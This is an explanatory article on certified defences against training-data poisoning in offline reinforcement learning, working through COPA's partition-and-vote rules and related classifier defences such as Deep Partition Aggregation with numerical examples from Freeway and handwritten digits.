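# Splitting training data and combining policies to resist data poisoning in reinforcement learning

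## Poisoned trajectories and what a certificate promises

In a data poisoning attack, someone adds false examples to a machine-learning system's training data, or alters or deletes true ones, which changes how the trained system behaves. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose a series of actions that collect reward, is vulnerable to poisoning whenever the training data come from somebody else. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed a defence that comes with a proof. The defence splits the recorded episodes into separate parts, trains a policy on each, and lets the policies vote. The value of the proof depends on which attacks it covers and what it guarantees about the trained policy.

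### Learning to play Freeway from recordings

Wu and colleagues tested their defence in environments including Freeway, a 1981 Atari 2600 game simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. The player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, and a collision sends it back. A game lasts two minutes and sixteen seconds. In the version the Farama Foundation maintains for researchers, the player has three actions (do nothing, move up, move down) and scores one point each time a chicken reaches the top of the screen.

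At each step the program receives a state, here the image on the screen, and picks an action. It then gets a reward, which is one point for a completed crossing and otherwise nothing, and the game moves to the next state. The state, action, reward and next state make up a transition. The sequence of transitions in one recorded game, or episode, is a trajectory. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Formally, this setup is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a rule for the probability of each next state, a distribution of starting states, and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. The total reward is the sum of the rewards over those H steps, which in Freeway is the number of crossings. J(π) is the average total reward of a policy π when chance affects the outcome.

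In the Atari game Freeway, moving up is usually the right choice. The chicken has to wait only when traffic is about to hit it, so Wu and colleagues find very few "bottleneck states", which are states where poisoning can change the agent's choice more easily than elsewhere. In Breakout, another Atari game they tested, the moment when the ball nears the paddle is a bottleneck state.

A program can learn the Atari game Freeway by playing it repeatedly, but offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from recorded experience alone. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point to healthcare, autonomous driving and robotics as fields where trial and error can be too costly or too dangerous. A policy trained offline depends on whoever made the recordings. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An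 Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a dataset by training several agents on each of 60 Atari games for 200 million frames, then trained new policies from those logs without any further play. Wu and colleagues built their code on that work. The Farama Foundation offers a ready-made *Freeway* dataset for download, with a one-line description that identifies it as expert data from a particular trained agent.

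Anyone who uses such data has to trust much of it without checking it. The Freeway dataset of Wu and colleagues contains 121,892 trajectories. If each is a full game, it would take a person more than six months to watch them all at normal speed.

It is less clear how likely an attack is in practice. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that anyone can share experience data and that developers train on it to save effort, so a malicious contributor needs to control only a share of the data. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), notes that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use for training. It also judges poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases it documents are Microsoft's Tay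 chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from what users sent them. None was a policy trained offline from recorded episodes, so for now the case for worrying about this setting rests almost entirely on how open the data supply is.

### What the attacker may change

COPA's threat model, which defines what an attacker can and cannot do, lets them add, remove, or replace trajectories. The forged trajectories can have any content and need not resemble a game anyone could have played. In one proof, Wu and colleagues insert a trajectory that consists of a single step with an infinite reward. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) distinguish attacks of this sort from bounded ones, in which every altered example must stay within a fixed distance of the original. COPA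 sets no such distance and limits only the number of trajectories added, removed, or replaced.

The attacker can change only the training data. The training algorithm stays as the defender wrote it, and nobody tampers with the screen image or the traffic when the finished policy runs. Wu and colleagues warn users not to trust the guarantee where an attacker can modify the algorithm or change many trajectories.

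COPA counts changes using the poisoning size, which is the number of trajectories that appear in exactly one of the two datasets, clean and poisoned. Suppose the clean dataset consists of five recorded games, A to E. Adding a forged game F is an attack of size 1, and so is deleting game C. Replacing C with a forgery C′ is an attack of size 2, because C appears only in the clean dataset and C′ only in the poisoned one. The count comes from work on classifiers. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) treats a distorted example as the removal of the original followed by the insertion of the distorted version. Counting a replacement as two changes also makes practical sense, because C and C′ can land in different partitions when the defender splits the data, and so affect two of the voting policies.

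A guarantee up to size 10 therefore covers ten forged additions, five replacements, or four replacements and two deletions. Changing a trajectory counts as 2 no matter how much of it changes, so editing the reward at one step of game C counts the same as rewriting the whole game.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two levels of attack, and at both they count an alteration as one change, where COPA counts two. In trajectory-level poisoning, the attacker corrupts the collection of the data. One altered step can then change everything that follows in the episode, so the sensible unit is the whole trajectory. In transition-level poisoning, the attacker edits individual recorded steps after collection. The rest of the trajectory stays as it was, so the unit is the single transition. A full game of Freeway, at 60 frames a second and one decision every four frames, has about 2,000 transitions, which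 gives the following sizes for some simple attacks.

| Attack on the Freeway data | COPA's poisoning size | Liu and colleagues, trajectory level | Liu and colleagues, transition level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one forged game | 1 | 1 | about 2,000 |
| Replace one game with a forgery | 2 | 1 | about 2,000 |
| Edit one step in one game | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit one step in each of 50 games | 100 | 50 | 50 |

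An attacker who edits 50 transitions touches at most 50 trajectories, so a guarantee against 50 altered trajectories also covers 50 altered transitions. But a guarantee against 50 altered transitions does not protect against even one forged game. Comparisons of published results must also account for the two ways of counting trajectories. A guarantee up to size 10 in COPA's count covers only five replacements, which Liu and colleagues would write as 5.

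### Surviving known attacks and ruling out all of them

Most defences are judged by whether they survive the attacks that somebody tried. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, regard such defences as best responses to particular attacks, and argue that an attacker can defeat them by finding one route that the defender overlooked. In their example, which concerns attacks on the inputs of a trained classifier, adversarial training added manipulated examples to the training data and stopped attacks that computed their manipulation in one step. Attackers then switched to computing it in several steps. Defensive distillation countered those attacks, but attackers later broke it too. NIST cites one team that bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs and another that circumvented 13 defences.

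All of that concerns tampering at test time. Defences against poisoning, such as filters that try to recognise poisoned examples, may not have as bad a record, but Sosnin and colleagues similarly complain that they tend to suit only one attack or one kind of model.

A certificate is a proven statement that a result holds for every possible attack up to a stated poisoning size. A single damaging dataset is enough to show that a defence fails, so the proof has to cover every poisoned dataset within that size. Testing can't cover them all, because forged trajectories can contain anything. The proof instead bounds the effect any such dataset could have, which COPA does by counting how many votes a given number of trajectories can change. The certificate therefore holds regardless of the attacker's skill, even if they know the data and the training procedure in full or use a method that hasn't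 been invented yet.

A correct certificate can still be too cautious. A certification method is sound if it never issues a false guarantee, and complete if it also certifies everything that is safe. COPA's certificates are sound, but whether they are complete depends on the voting rule and on what is being certified. If a method certifies an action up to poisoning size 6, and the best known attack needs size 40, the smallest poisoning that changes the action is larger than 6 and no larger than 40. Failing to certify an action at some size is therefore not evidence that an attack of that size exists.

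So far, that gap can be closed completely only on a small scale. Sosnin and colleagues express the attacker's changes, the whole training process and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. They certified small, linear models exactly, with the random starting point and the order of the training data fixed in advance.

### An unchanged action and a floor under the reward

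The obvious thing to certify about a classifier is that its answer for a given input stays the same. But a policy makes a long series of choices that add up to a result, so Wu and colleagues define two kinds of certificate for it.

One kind of certificate concerns a single action. Let D be the clean dataset and π the policy that the defender's whole procedure, including voting, produces from it. The action at state s is certified up to size K if π′(s) = π(s) for every policy π′ that the same procedure produces from a dataset within poisoning size K of D. The largest such K is the tolerable poisoning threshold at that state. (Some voting rules use several recent states, in which case s stands for the sequence.) The guarantee applies to a particular moment, which makes it attractive for safety. Wu and colleagues give the example of braking when a pedestrian appears. Levine and Feizi draw a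 similar contrast for classifiers, between guarantees for a specific input and earlier guarantees of average accuracy, which assumed that test data and clean training data came from the same distribution.

The other certificate is a reward bound, a number that J(π′) cannot fall below for any policy π′ trained on data within poisoning size K. If a clean policy makes 12 crossings and its reward bound at size 10 is 9, no attack of size 10 or less can reduce its crossings by more than three. Liu and colleagues certify the same two things, which they call action-level and policy-level robustness, but their guarantees hold with a stated high probability, while COPA's hold with certainty.

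Certifying individual actions does not generally bound the reward. Suppose the action "wait" is certified up to size 20 at one state, with a lorry in the next lane, but the threshold at another state, two lanes further on, is only 1. An attack of size 2 could make the chicken walk into a car at the second state, and the game would then pass through states that the clean policy never visited and nobody has certified. Action certificates do guarantee the reward if the game involves no chance and every action in the episode is certified up to size K, because a policy poisoned by an attack within that size must play the same episode. This guarantee holds only up to the lowest threshold in the episode, so a single state with a very low threshold makes it useless.

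A reward bound also doesn't guarantee any particular action. In Freeway, a poisoned policy might wait where the clean one would have moved up, cross a moment later, and finish with the same score. That difference is harmless in a game, but a policy driving a car could fail to brake once and still earn a good total reward for the drive, unless the reward function penalises that failure heavily enough to be reflected in the bound.

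An unchanged action may also be a bad one, because the definition compares the poisoned policy with the clean policy, and the clean policy can be wrong. A training procedure that ignores its data and always returns the policy "do nothing" has an unlimited tolerable poisoning threshold at every state, since no amount of poisoning changes its action. The reward bound shows the problem, because the chicken never leaves the kerb and the bound is therefore zero at every poisoning size. Cullen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a classifier that always gives the same answer can certify every input while being mostly wrong.

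Cullen and colleagues also object, in discussing manipulated inputs, that a certificate does not show whether an attack has already taken place. For poisoned training data, this objection can be partly answered. The definitions start from a clean dataset, while a real defender's dataset may already be poisoned, but the poisoning size is the same measured from either one. If the defender computes a threshold of 6 from the data in hand, then every dataset within size 6 of it leads to the same action. That includes the unknown clean dataset, provided the attacker made no more than six additions and removals. If the attacker made more, the certificate gives no assurance. An attacker who has already added several hundred forged games could have produced a large majority for walking into traffic, and the calculation would certify that choice with a high threshold.

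## Proofs for classifiers: separate partitions and a majority vote

The argument behind COPA's certificates comes from Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi developed for image classification. A classifier is an easier case than a policy because its answers don't affect later inputs. Levine and Feizi had earlier defended classifiers against attackers who alter a few pixels of a test image. That defence classified many copies of the image, each with most of its pixels blanked out, and took the most common answer. DPA similarly trains each classifier on a dataset with most of the examples missing.

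### Splitting, training and voting

The defender first chooses the number of partitions, u, and a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns any training example into a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by u is the example's partition number. Levine and Feizi used the sum of each image's pixel values as the hash. With 25 partitions, an image whose pixels sum to 30,107 goes into partition 7, because 30,107 = 1,204 × 25 + 7.

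The defender then trains one classifier on each partition, using only that partition's data. When a new image arrives, every classifier votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one with the lower class number wins.

Training has to be deterministic, so that the same set of examples always produces the same classifier. Neural network training isn't deterministic by default, because the initial weights are random and the data is usually shuffled. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the images within each partition and fixed the random seed. They used a different seed for each partition, because classifiers that shared a seed tended to make the same mistakes, even though they had no training images in common.

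### The proof, with numbers

Suppose an attacker adds or removes at most r training examples. The hash function assigns each of these examples to a single partition and every other example to the same partition as before, so at least u − r partitions are unchanged. Because training is deterministic, those partitions produce the same classifiers, which cast the same votes. The attacker can therefore change at most r votes.

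The most damaging change moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the vote margin by two. The winner is safe as long as r is no more than half the margin, with one correction for ties. If n(c) is the number of votes for the winning class c, the certificate is

ρ = ⌊ (n(c) − max [n(c′) + t(c′)]) / 2 ⌋

where the maximum runs over all other classes c′, t(c′) is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

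Suppose 25 classifiers are trained to distinguish the handwritten digits 1, 7 and 9. For one image, 14 vote for 7, six for 1 and five for 9. A tie between 1 and 7 goes to 1, so 1 is treated as having seven votes, and its bound is (14 − 7)/2, which rounds down to 3. The digit 9 would lose a tie with 7, so its bound is (14 − 5)/2, which rounds down to 4. The certificate is the smaller bound, 3. After three insertions, 7 still beats 1 by at least 11 votes to 9. After four, they could tie at 10 votes each, which would change the answer to 1.

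This proof doesn't depend on how neural networks learn. It assumes that the attacker completely controls any classifier whose partition they touch, although a single forged image may have little effect in practice. It also assumes that every forgery lands in a different partition whose classifier was voting for the winner. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) say researchers wrongly assume that attackers can easily aim forgeries at a chosen classifier by adjusting the pixel sum. They suggest a hash function that multiplies each pixel by a random weight, which makes aiming harder. But the certificate covers an attacker who can choose the partition for every forgery, so it holds with either hash function.

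### What breaks the proof

The hash value must depend only on the example itself. Suppose a defender instead sorts six images, A to F, and deals them in turn into three partitions, which gives {A, D}, {B, E} and {C, F}. If an attacker inserts a forged image X that falls between C and D in the order, the partitions become {A, X, F}, {B, D} and {C, E}. This one insertion changes all three partitions, so the attacker could change every vote and the certificate is zero.

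Levine and Feizi do use sorted order in a variant of DPA for attackers who can change labels but not images. Sorting is safe there because the attacker can't change the order, and it makes the partitions more equal in size. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, sorting raised the median certificate from 606 changed labels to 645. Because the attacker can't change the images, every classifier in this variant can also train on all of them, as long as it uses only the labels in its own partition.

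Sharing data between training sets weakens the certificate if an attacker can alter that data. If each image in the digit example went into three of the 25 training sets, one forged image could change three votes and cut the margin by six. The certificate would fall from 3 to 1. A defender who knows about the sharing can account for it when computing the certificate, but sharing is easy to overlook. Levine and Feizi built on existing code that rescaled pixel values using constants computed from the whole training set, even when it trained on a small part of it. A forged image would shift those constants and so change the input to every classifier. They call this a minor error, and one image would shift the constants only slightly. But the proof requires classifiers trained on unaltered partitions to stay exactly the same, and even a slight difference can change a vote. They corrected the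 error by computing the constants separately for each partition.

### What DPA certified in 2020

Levine and Feizi measured the share of test images that DPA both classified correctly and certified against a given number of insertions or deletions. On MNIST, with 3,000 partitions, DPA did this for at least half of the test images against 509 insertions or deletions, equal to 0.85% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, the highest number it reached for half of the test images was nine, with 50 partitions. That is less than 0.02% of the training data. On a German set of 39,209 traffic-sign photographs, the highest number was 20. To their knowledge, nobody had previously certified individual predictions against arbitrary insertions and deletions.

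The difference comes from how much a classifier can learn from a small partition. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most u/2 changes, so large certificates require many partitions. Each of the 3,000 MNIST classifiers learned from about 20 images and was right about half the time on its own, which was enough for a strong majority. On CIFAR-10, each of the 1,000 classifiers learned from about 50 photographs and was right only 23% of the time. Their combined vote was wrong on more than half of the test images, so no certificate could cover half of them. DPA can therefore certify more when a learner needs fewer examples, and the later Lethal Dose Conjecture extends this relationship to other defences.

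### Random subsets, and how many of them one example can reach

DPA uses each example once. Bagging, a much older way of combining classifiers, draws many random subsets of the training data, so the same example can appear in several. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved a certificate for bagging at about the same time as Levine and Feizi proved theirs for DPA.

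The bagging proof uses probabilities instead of vote counts. Suppose the dataset has n examples, each classifier trains on k random draws from it, and the attacker modifies r examples. The chance that a subset contains none of the modified examples is (1 − r/n)^k. The attacker may control the votes of all other subsets, so the winning class is safe if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)^k]. On MNIST with k = 100 and 100 modified images, a subset contains none of them with a probability of about 0.85. The other 15% of subsets contain at least one, so the winner needs a lead of about 31 percentage points.

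Training a classifier on every possible subset is infeasible, so Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 and used their votes to estimate a lower bound on the winner's probability and an upper bound on the runner-up's. By default, the certificates for all 10,000 test images hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence, and the method abstains when it can't separate the top two classes. Unlike a DPA certificate, a bagging certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, but it doesn't require training to be deterministic.

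Whether bagging certifies more than DPA depends on the attack. Jia and colleagues used bagging to certify 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 poisoned examples. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports 92.11% for DPA at attack size 100. However, Jia and colleagues count a modified example as one change, while DPA counts it as two, so 100 modified images correspond to a DPA attack size of 200, where DPA certifies 86.45%. Bagging was therefore ahead against modifications and about level against insertions, though the networks differed.

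On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues reported that DPA certified more than 46% of test images against ten insertions and about 34% against 20, while bagging certified less than 40% and 25%, respectively. Modifying ten photographs again counts as an attack of size 20 for DPA, so its advantage may disappear for modifications. In principle, separate partitions are also only slightly more exposed than random subsets. Levine and Feizi calculated that if an attacker changes 200 labels in a set of 60,000 images and each classifier trains on 50 labels, the attacker reaches 15.4% of random subsets and at most 16.7% of separate partitions.

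A defender could also draw the random subsets once and keep them, which makes the certificate deterministic. But some examples then land in many subsets by chance, and an attacker would alter those first. With 50,000 images and 50 subsets of 2,000, the average image is in two subsets, while a few dozen are likely to be in eight or more. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposed hash bagging, which avoids this problem by putting every image in exactly two subsets. One hash function splits the data into 25 separate subsets, and a second splits the same data differently into another 25. In the proof, an insertion can then change two votes instead of one.

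With only one hash function, hash bagging is the same as DPA, but using more lets the defender choose the size and number of the subsets independently. Chen and colleagues report stronger certificates than ordinary bagging gives, at comparable accuracy. Their construction conflicts with the rule that a hash must depend on the example alone, because they calculate the number of subsets per hash function by dividing the dataset size by the subset size and rounding down. In the case above that gives 25, but if an attacker deletes a single image it gives 24, and nearly every image moves to a different subset. For the certificate to cover insertions and deletions, the defender has to fix that number in advance.

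Chen and colleagues also certify a whole test set at once, by computing the largest number of predictions that a single poisoned dataset could change. The usual count of certified images is based on a separate worst case for each image, as if the attacker could prepare a different poisoned dataset for each one, but a real attacker has to choose one dataset for all of them. The exact calculation is too slow for large test sets, so they divide the images into groups and add up the worst case for each group. The benefit can be small. When Wang and colleagues compared the two measures for DPA on CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, the certified share at size 1 rose from 67.85% to 68.79%.

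### Getting more from each example and each vote

DPA's proof assumes that every forged example takes a vote from the winner. Wang and colleagues designed Finite Aggregation so that an attacker usually can't do that much damage. The defender splits the data into u × d small parts and copies each part into d of the u × d training sets. Each classifier still learns from 1/u of the data on average, and each example still reaches 1/u of the classifiers. But the d classifiers that an example reaches will often disagree. If the attacker makes all of them vote for a rival, the margin falls by two for each one that supported the winner, by one for each that supported a third class, and by nothing for each that already supported the rival. The defender calculates this loss for every part and adds up the r largest to get the loss from the worst attack of size r.

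In an example from Wang and colleagues, six DPA classifiers classify a picture of a cat. Three vote for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One forged training image can turn a cat vote into a dog vote, leaving cat and dog tied at two votes each. With d = 2 there are 12 classifiers, six of which vote for cat and two for dog. If no part of the data is used to train two of the classifiers that vote for cat, the attacker can at worst remove one cat vote and add two dog votes, and cat still wins five to four.

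Finite Aggregation raised the share of certified test images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs. Those gains required 32 times as many classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, the new proof gave 38% of test images a larger certificate than DPA's did, and the average increase for those images was just over one insertion.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes the vote but not the training. In DPA, a classifier that votes for the third-placed class has no influence on the choice between the top two. Run-Off Election adds a second round, in which every classifier votes for whichever of the top two it scores higher. This requires a score for every class from each classifier, which neural networks normally provide.

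In the digit example, 7 and 1 go through to the second round. Suppose four of the five classifiers that voted for 9 score 7 above 1. Then 7 wins the second round by 18 votes to 7, and an attacker must change six votes to reverse the result. The proof must also cover other routes. The attacker could move both 1 and 9 ahead of 7 in the first round, which also takes six changes. Or they could get 9 into the second round in place of 1 and make it win there, which again takes six changes if four of the six classifiers that voted for 1 score 7 above 9. The certificate is one less than the fewest changes that any route needs, so it rises from 3 to 5.

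Rezaei and colleagues gained up to 4.73 points over DPA on MNIST without training more classifiers, and up to 4.79 over Finite Aggregation. Their headline gain of 27 points, however, comes from a variant that trains 32 networks on each partition, with different random seeds, and averages their scores. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images they certified, with u = 50 throughout.

| Method | Networks trained | Size 10 | Size 10, with run-off | Size 20 | Size 20, with run-off |
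|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 46.44% | 49.09% | 19.36% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 16 | 800 | 48.85% | 51.18% | 19.90% | 22.08% |
| Finite Aggregation, d = 32 | 1,600 | 50.31% | 52.55% | 19.93% | 21.97% |
| DPA with 16 networks per partition | 800 | 50.94% | 52.71% | 25.97% | 27.47% |
| DPA with 32 networks per partition | 1,600 | 60.89% | 61.51% | 46.95% | 47.61% |

At size 20, the run-off accounts for 0.66 points of the difference between 19.93% and 47.61%, and the extra networks account for the rest. The gain from the extra networks looks odd, because going from 16 to 32 networks per partition added 21 points at size 20, while the same doubling on the traffic signs added less than one. The gains of two to five points from the run-off are better supported, because they recur across datasets and methods.

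### From images to trajectories

No published work appears to apply bagging, hash bagging, Finite Aggregation or Run-Off Election to recorded trajectories. DPA's proof transfers easily to a vote at a single state, with trajectories in place of images and actions in place of classes. The defender has to hash whole trajectories, because hashing transitions separately could spread the roughly 2,000 transitions of one forged Freeway game across all 50 partitions. Rescaling the rewards or screen images with averages from the whole dataset would repeat the mistake with the pixel constants, because one forged trajectory could then affect every partition.

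Finite Aggregation would need no new proof for a single state, but it would require training d times as many subpolicies. With d = 32, a defender who now trains 50 would have to train 1,600. Run-Off Election would take much less computation to try. It requires subpolicies that score every action, as they do in methods that estimate each action's value. Different subpolicies can use different scales, because each one only compares two of its own scores. The gain depends on how many votes go to actions outside the top two. Freeway has three actions, so the second round could redistribute the votes for only one of them, and in a task with two actions it would change nothing.

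Bagging would be hard to apply to a policy because Jia and colleagues divide their 0.1% chance of error among a known number of test images, while a policy keeps making new decisions for as long as it is in use. The defender would have to limit the number of certified decisions in advance or accept a growing chance that at least one certificate is wrong. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection about online services that classify an unlimited number of inputs.

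Chen and colleagues' certificate for a whole test set looks promising for policies, since the attacker has to use the same poisoned dataset at every step of an episode. Extending it to policies would require combining their count of changeable votes with a search through the paths an episode could take, because the certificate assumes a fixed list of test images, and one changed action in an episode leads to states that were never on the list.

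## Proofs about single actions: voting at one state or over several

COPA, by Wu and colleagues, trains a subpolicy on each partition of the recorded trajectories and has three rules for combining the subpolicies' votes. The simplest, PARL, counts votes only at the current state, so DPA's proof applies almost unchanged. TPARL and DPARL also count votes from the steps just before. Image classification has no equivalent of those earlier steps, so these two rules need their own proofs.

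### From recorded games to subpolicies

The defender chooses the number of partitions, u, and a hash function, then assigns each whole trajectory to a partition using DPA's remainder rule. For the Atari games, the hash is the sum of all pixel values in the trajectory's frames. Wu and colleagues' third test environment, a driving simulator called Highway, describes each state by the vehicles' positions and speeds, which are decimal numbers stored as 32 bits each. The hash treats the first 16 bits and the last 16 bits of each number as two whole numbers, adds them, and sums the results over the trajectory.

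With 50 partitions, each gets about 2,400 of the 121,892 Freeway trajectories. The defender runs an ordinary offline reinforcement-learning algorithm on each partition, producing 50 subpolicies. Wu and colleagues tried DQN, which estimates the average future reward of each action, and QR-DQN and C51, which estimate how that reward is distributed. The proofs hold for any algorithm whose output depends only on the data in its partition. They also require a finite list of actions, because votes for steering angles of 3.1 and 3.2 degrees would count as votes for different actions.

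The same partition must always produce the same subpolicy. Training on the Atari games sampled a million pieces of data at random in each epoch, so the defender has to fix the random seed, as Levine and Feizi did. COPA's proofs hold even if an attacker knows the seed, because they count the partitions the attacker changes and don't depend on what the attacker knows. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) distinguishes attackers who can plan around the learner's random choices from weaker ones who can't, and COPA's proofs cover the stronger kind.

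Wu and colleagues compute their hash from the states alone, which makes the certificates stronger than they look against attacks that change only rewards. If an attacker edits the rewards in a recorded game but leaves every frame unchanged, the game keeps its pixel sum and stays in the same partition. COPA still counts this as a replacement, of size 2, but it can affect only one subpolicy. A threshold of 10 therefore covers ten games with edited rewards, although their total poisoning size is 20. Levine and Feizi deliberately use the same effect in their defence against changed labels.

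### PARL: the votes at the current state

PARL stands for Per-State Partition Aggregation. At state s, let n(a) be the number of subpolicies that choose action a. The aggregated policy takes the action with the most votes, and a tie goes to whichever action comes first in a fixed order. If a is the winning action, its tolerable poisoning threshold is DPA's certificate with actions in place of classes:

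K̄ = ⌊ (n(a) − max [n(a′) + t(a′)]) / 2 ⌋

This is half the vote margin after tie-breaking, rounded down. As before, t(a′) is 1 if a′ would win a tie against a and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 Freeway subpolicies cast 34 votes for "move up", 12 for "do nothing" and 4 for "move down", and "do nothing" comes first in the tie-breaking order. The threshold is (34 − 13)/2, rounded down to 10. An attack of size 10 affects at most 10 partitions, so at worst "move up" still leads by 24 votes to 22. An attack of size 11 could produce a tie at 23, which "do nothing" would win.

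Wu and colleagues prove that this threshold is tight by constructing a successful attack that uses one more trajectory. In the Freeway case, the attacker picks any 11 of the 34 subpolicies that vote for "move up" and adds one forged trajectory to each of their partitions. Each forged trajectory is a single step in which the agent is at state s, does nothing and receives an infinite reward. The attacker adjusts the next state in each one until the hash sends it to the intended partition. The construction also specifies a learner that memorises its training data, finds the recorded state nearest to the current one, and takes the action that earned the most reward there. All 11 subpolicies then switch to "do nothing".

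The construction shows that a larger threshold can't be proved from the votes alone. It doesn't show that an attack of size 11 would work on a real Freeway policy, because nobody would deploy the learner it uses, and a DQN trained on 2,400 games would probably not change its choice because of one forged step. A better certificate would have to use information about how the learner responds to data, or exclude some forgeries, such as those with infinite rewards.

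### TPARL: the votes over a fixed window

PARL's threshold is small wherever the vote is close, and Wu and colleagues expect attackers to target those states. Their remedy relies on tasks having temporal continuity, where the right action seldom changes from one step to the next. In such tasks, the votes at the last few states are also evidence about what to do now. If the subpolicies agreed at those states, their votes can outweigh a close vote at the current one.

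TPARL, or Temporal Partition Aggregation, adds up the votes over a window of the W most recent states, including the current one, and takes the action with the highest total. If fewer than W states have occurred in the episode, it uses all of them. Let w be the number of states in the window and N(a) the total number of votes for action a. Each of the u subpolicies casts w votes, so there are u × w votes in total.

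An attacker who reaches a partition may now control w votes instead of one. How much damage this does depends on how the subpolicy was voting. Let vᵢ(a) be the number of states in the window at which subpolicy i chooses a. If the attacker makes it choose a rival action a′ at every state, the winner loses vᵢ(a) votes, and the rival gains a vote at each state where the subpolicy wasn't choosing a′ already. The margin shrinks by

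hᵢ = vᵢ(a) + w − vᵢ(a′).

The damage is 2w for a subpolicy that always voted for the winner and zero for one that always voted for the rival. The margin that can absorb this damage is δ = N(a) − N(a′) − t(a′), with t(a′) defined as before.

The worst attack of size p corrupts the p subpolicies with the largest values of h. So the defender sorts these values from largest to smallest, adds them up one at a time, and stops just before the sum exceeds δ:

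K̄ = min over a′ ≠ a of max { p : h₍₁₎ + h₍₂₎ + … + h₍ₚ₎ ≤ δ }

where h₍₁₎ is the largest value, h₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. The defender repeats the calculation for every rival action and keeps the smallest result. For any attack of size K̄ or less, the damage is at most the sum of the K̄ largest values, so no rival can overtake the winner.

Assuming that every corrupted subpolicy reduces the margin by the full 2w can lose the certificate altogether, as an example from Wu and colleagues shows. Three subpolicies each choose action 1 at four states and action 2 at the fifth, the current state. Over this window of five states, action 1 leads by 12 votes to 3, a margin of 9. Each subpolicy already gives one of its votes to action 2, so corrupting it reduces the margin by at most 4 + 5 − 1 = 8, and action 1 survives one corruption. The cruder calculation allows for a reduction of 10, which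 is more than the margin, so it cannot certify action 1 against even one corruption.

TPARL's threshold is tight in the same sense as PARL's. The forged trajectory now contains all w states in the window, each paired with the rival action and an infinite reward. The attacker adds one copy to the partition of each of the K̄ + 1 most damaging subpolicies, varying the next states so that each copy hashes to the intended partition. The same memorising learner then votes for the rival action throughout the window. Each corruption does exactly hᵢ of damage, and the total exceeds δ.

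Pooling votes over several states raises the threshold only when the subpolicies agreed more at some earlier states than they do now. A window of four gives four times as many votes, but each corrupted subpolicy can also do four times as much damage. If all 50 subpolicies agree at all four states, for example, the threshold is about 25, the same as for the current state alone.

Pooling can also lower a threshold. Suppose all 50 subpolicies vote to do nothing at the current state, but at each of the previous three states the same 30 voted to do nothing and the other 20 voted to move up. PARL's threshold for "do nothing" is 25. Over a window of four states, "do nothing" leads by 140 votes to 60, a margin of 80. Corrupting any one of the 30 can reduce that margin by 8, so TPARL's threshold is only 10.

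### Six subpolicies over eight states

Wu and colleagues compare the rules using an example with two actions, six subpolicies and eight consecutive states, s0 to s7. The table shows the action each subpolicy chooses when the data is not poisoned. The aggregated policy must act at s7, and action 1 wins any tie.

| Subpolicies | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
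| Each of the first three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of the next two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The sixth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

PARL counts only the votes at s7, which are split three to three. Action 1 wins the tie, but its threshold is 0, because one corrupted subpolicy could make the vote four to two for action 2.

With a window of seven, TPARL counts the votes from s1 to s7. Action 1 receives seven votes from each of the first three subpolicies, six from each of the next two, and three from the sixth, for a total of 36. Action 2 receives the remaining six, so the margin is 30. Corrupting one of the first three subpolicies can reduce the margin by up to 7 + 7 − 0 = 14. The maximum reduction is 6 + 7 − 1 = 12 for each of the next two and 3 + 7 − 4 = 6 for the sixth.

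The attacker starts with the subpolicies whose corruption most reduces action 1's margin. Two corruptions at 14 each reduce the margin of 30 by 28, so action 1 still wins by 22 votes to 20. A third brings the total reduction to 42, and action 2 wins by 27 to 15. The threshold is therefore 2.

### DPARL: a window chosen at each step

TPARL uses a fixed window size, but the best size depends on how quickly the right action changes and may vary within an episode. DPARL, or Dynamic Temporal Partition Aggregation, chooses a window size at every step, up to a maximum of Wmax. For each possible size W, it adds up the votes over the last W states and divides the top action's lead over the runner-up by W. It then takes the winning action from the window with the largest average lead. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the maximum was five and the average window was between 2.0 and 2.8 states, depending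 on the environment, the learning algorithm and the number of partitions.

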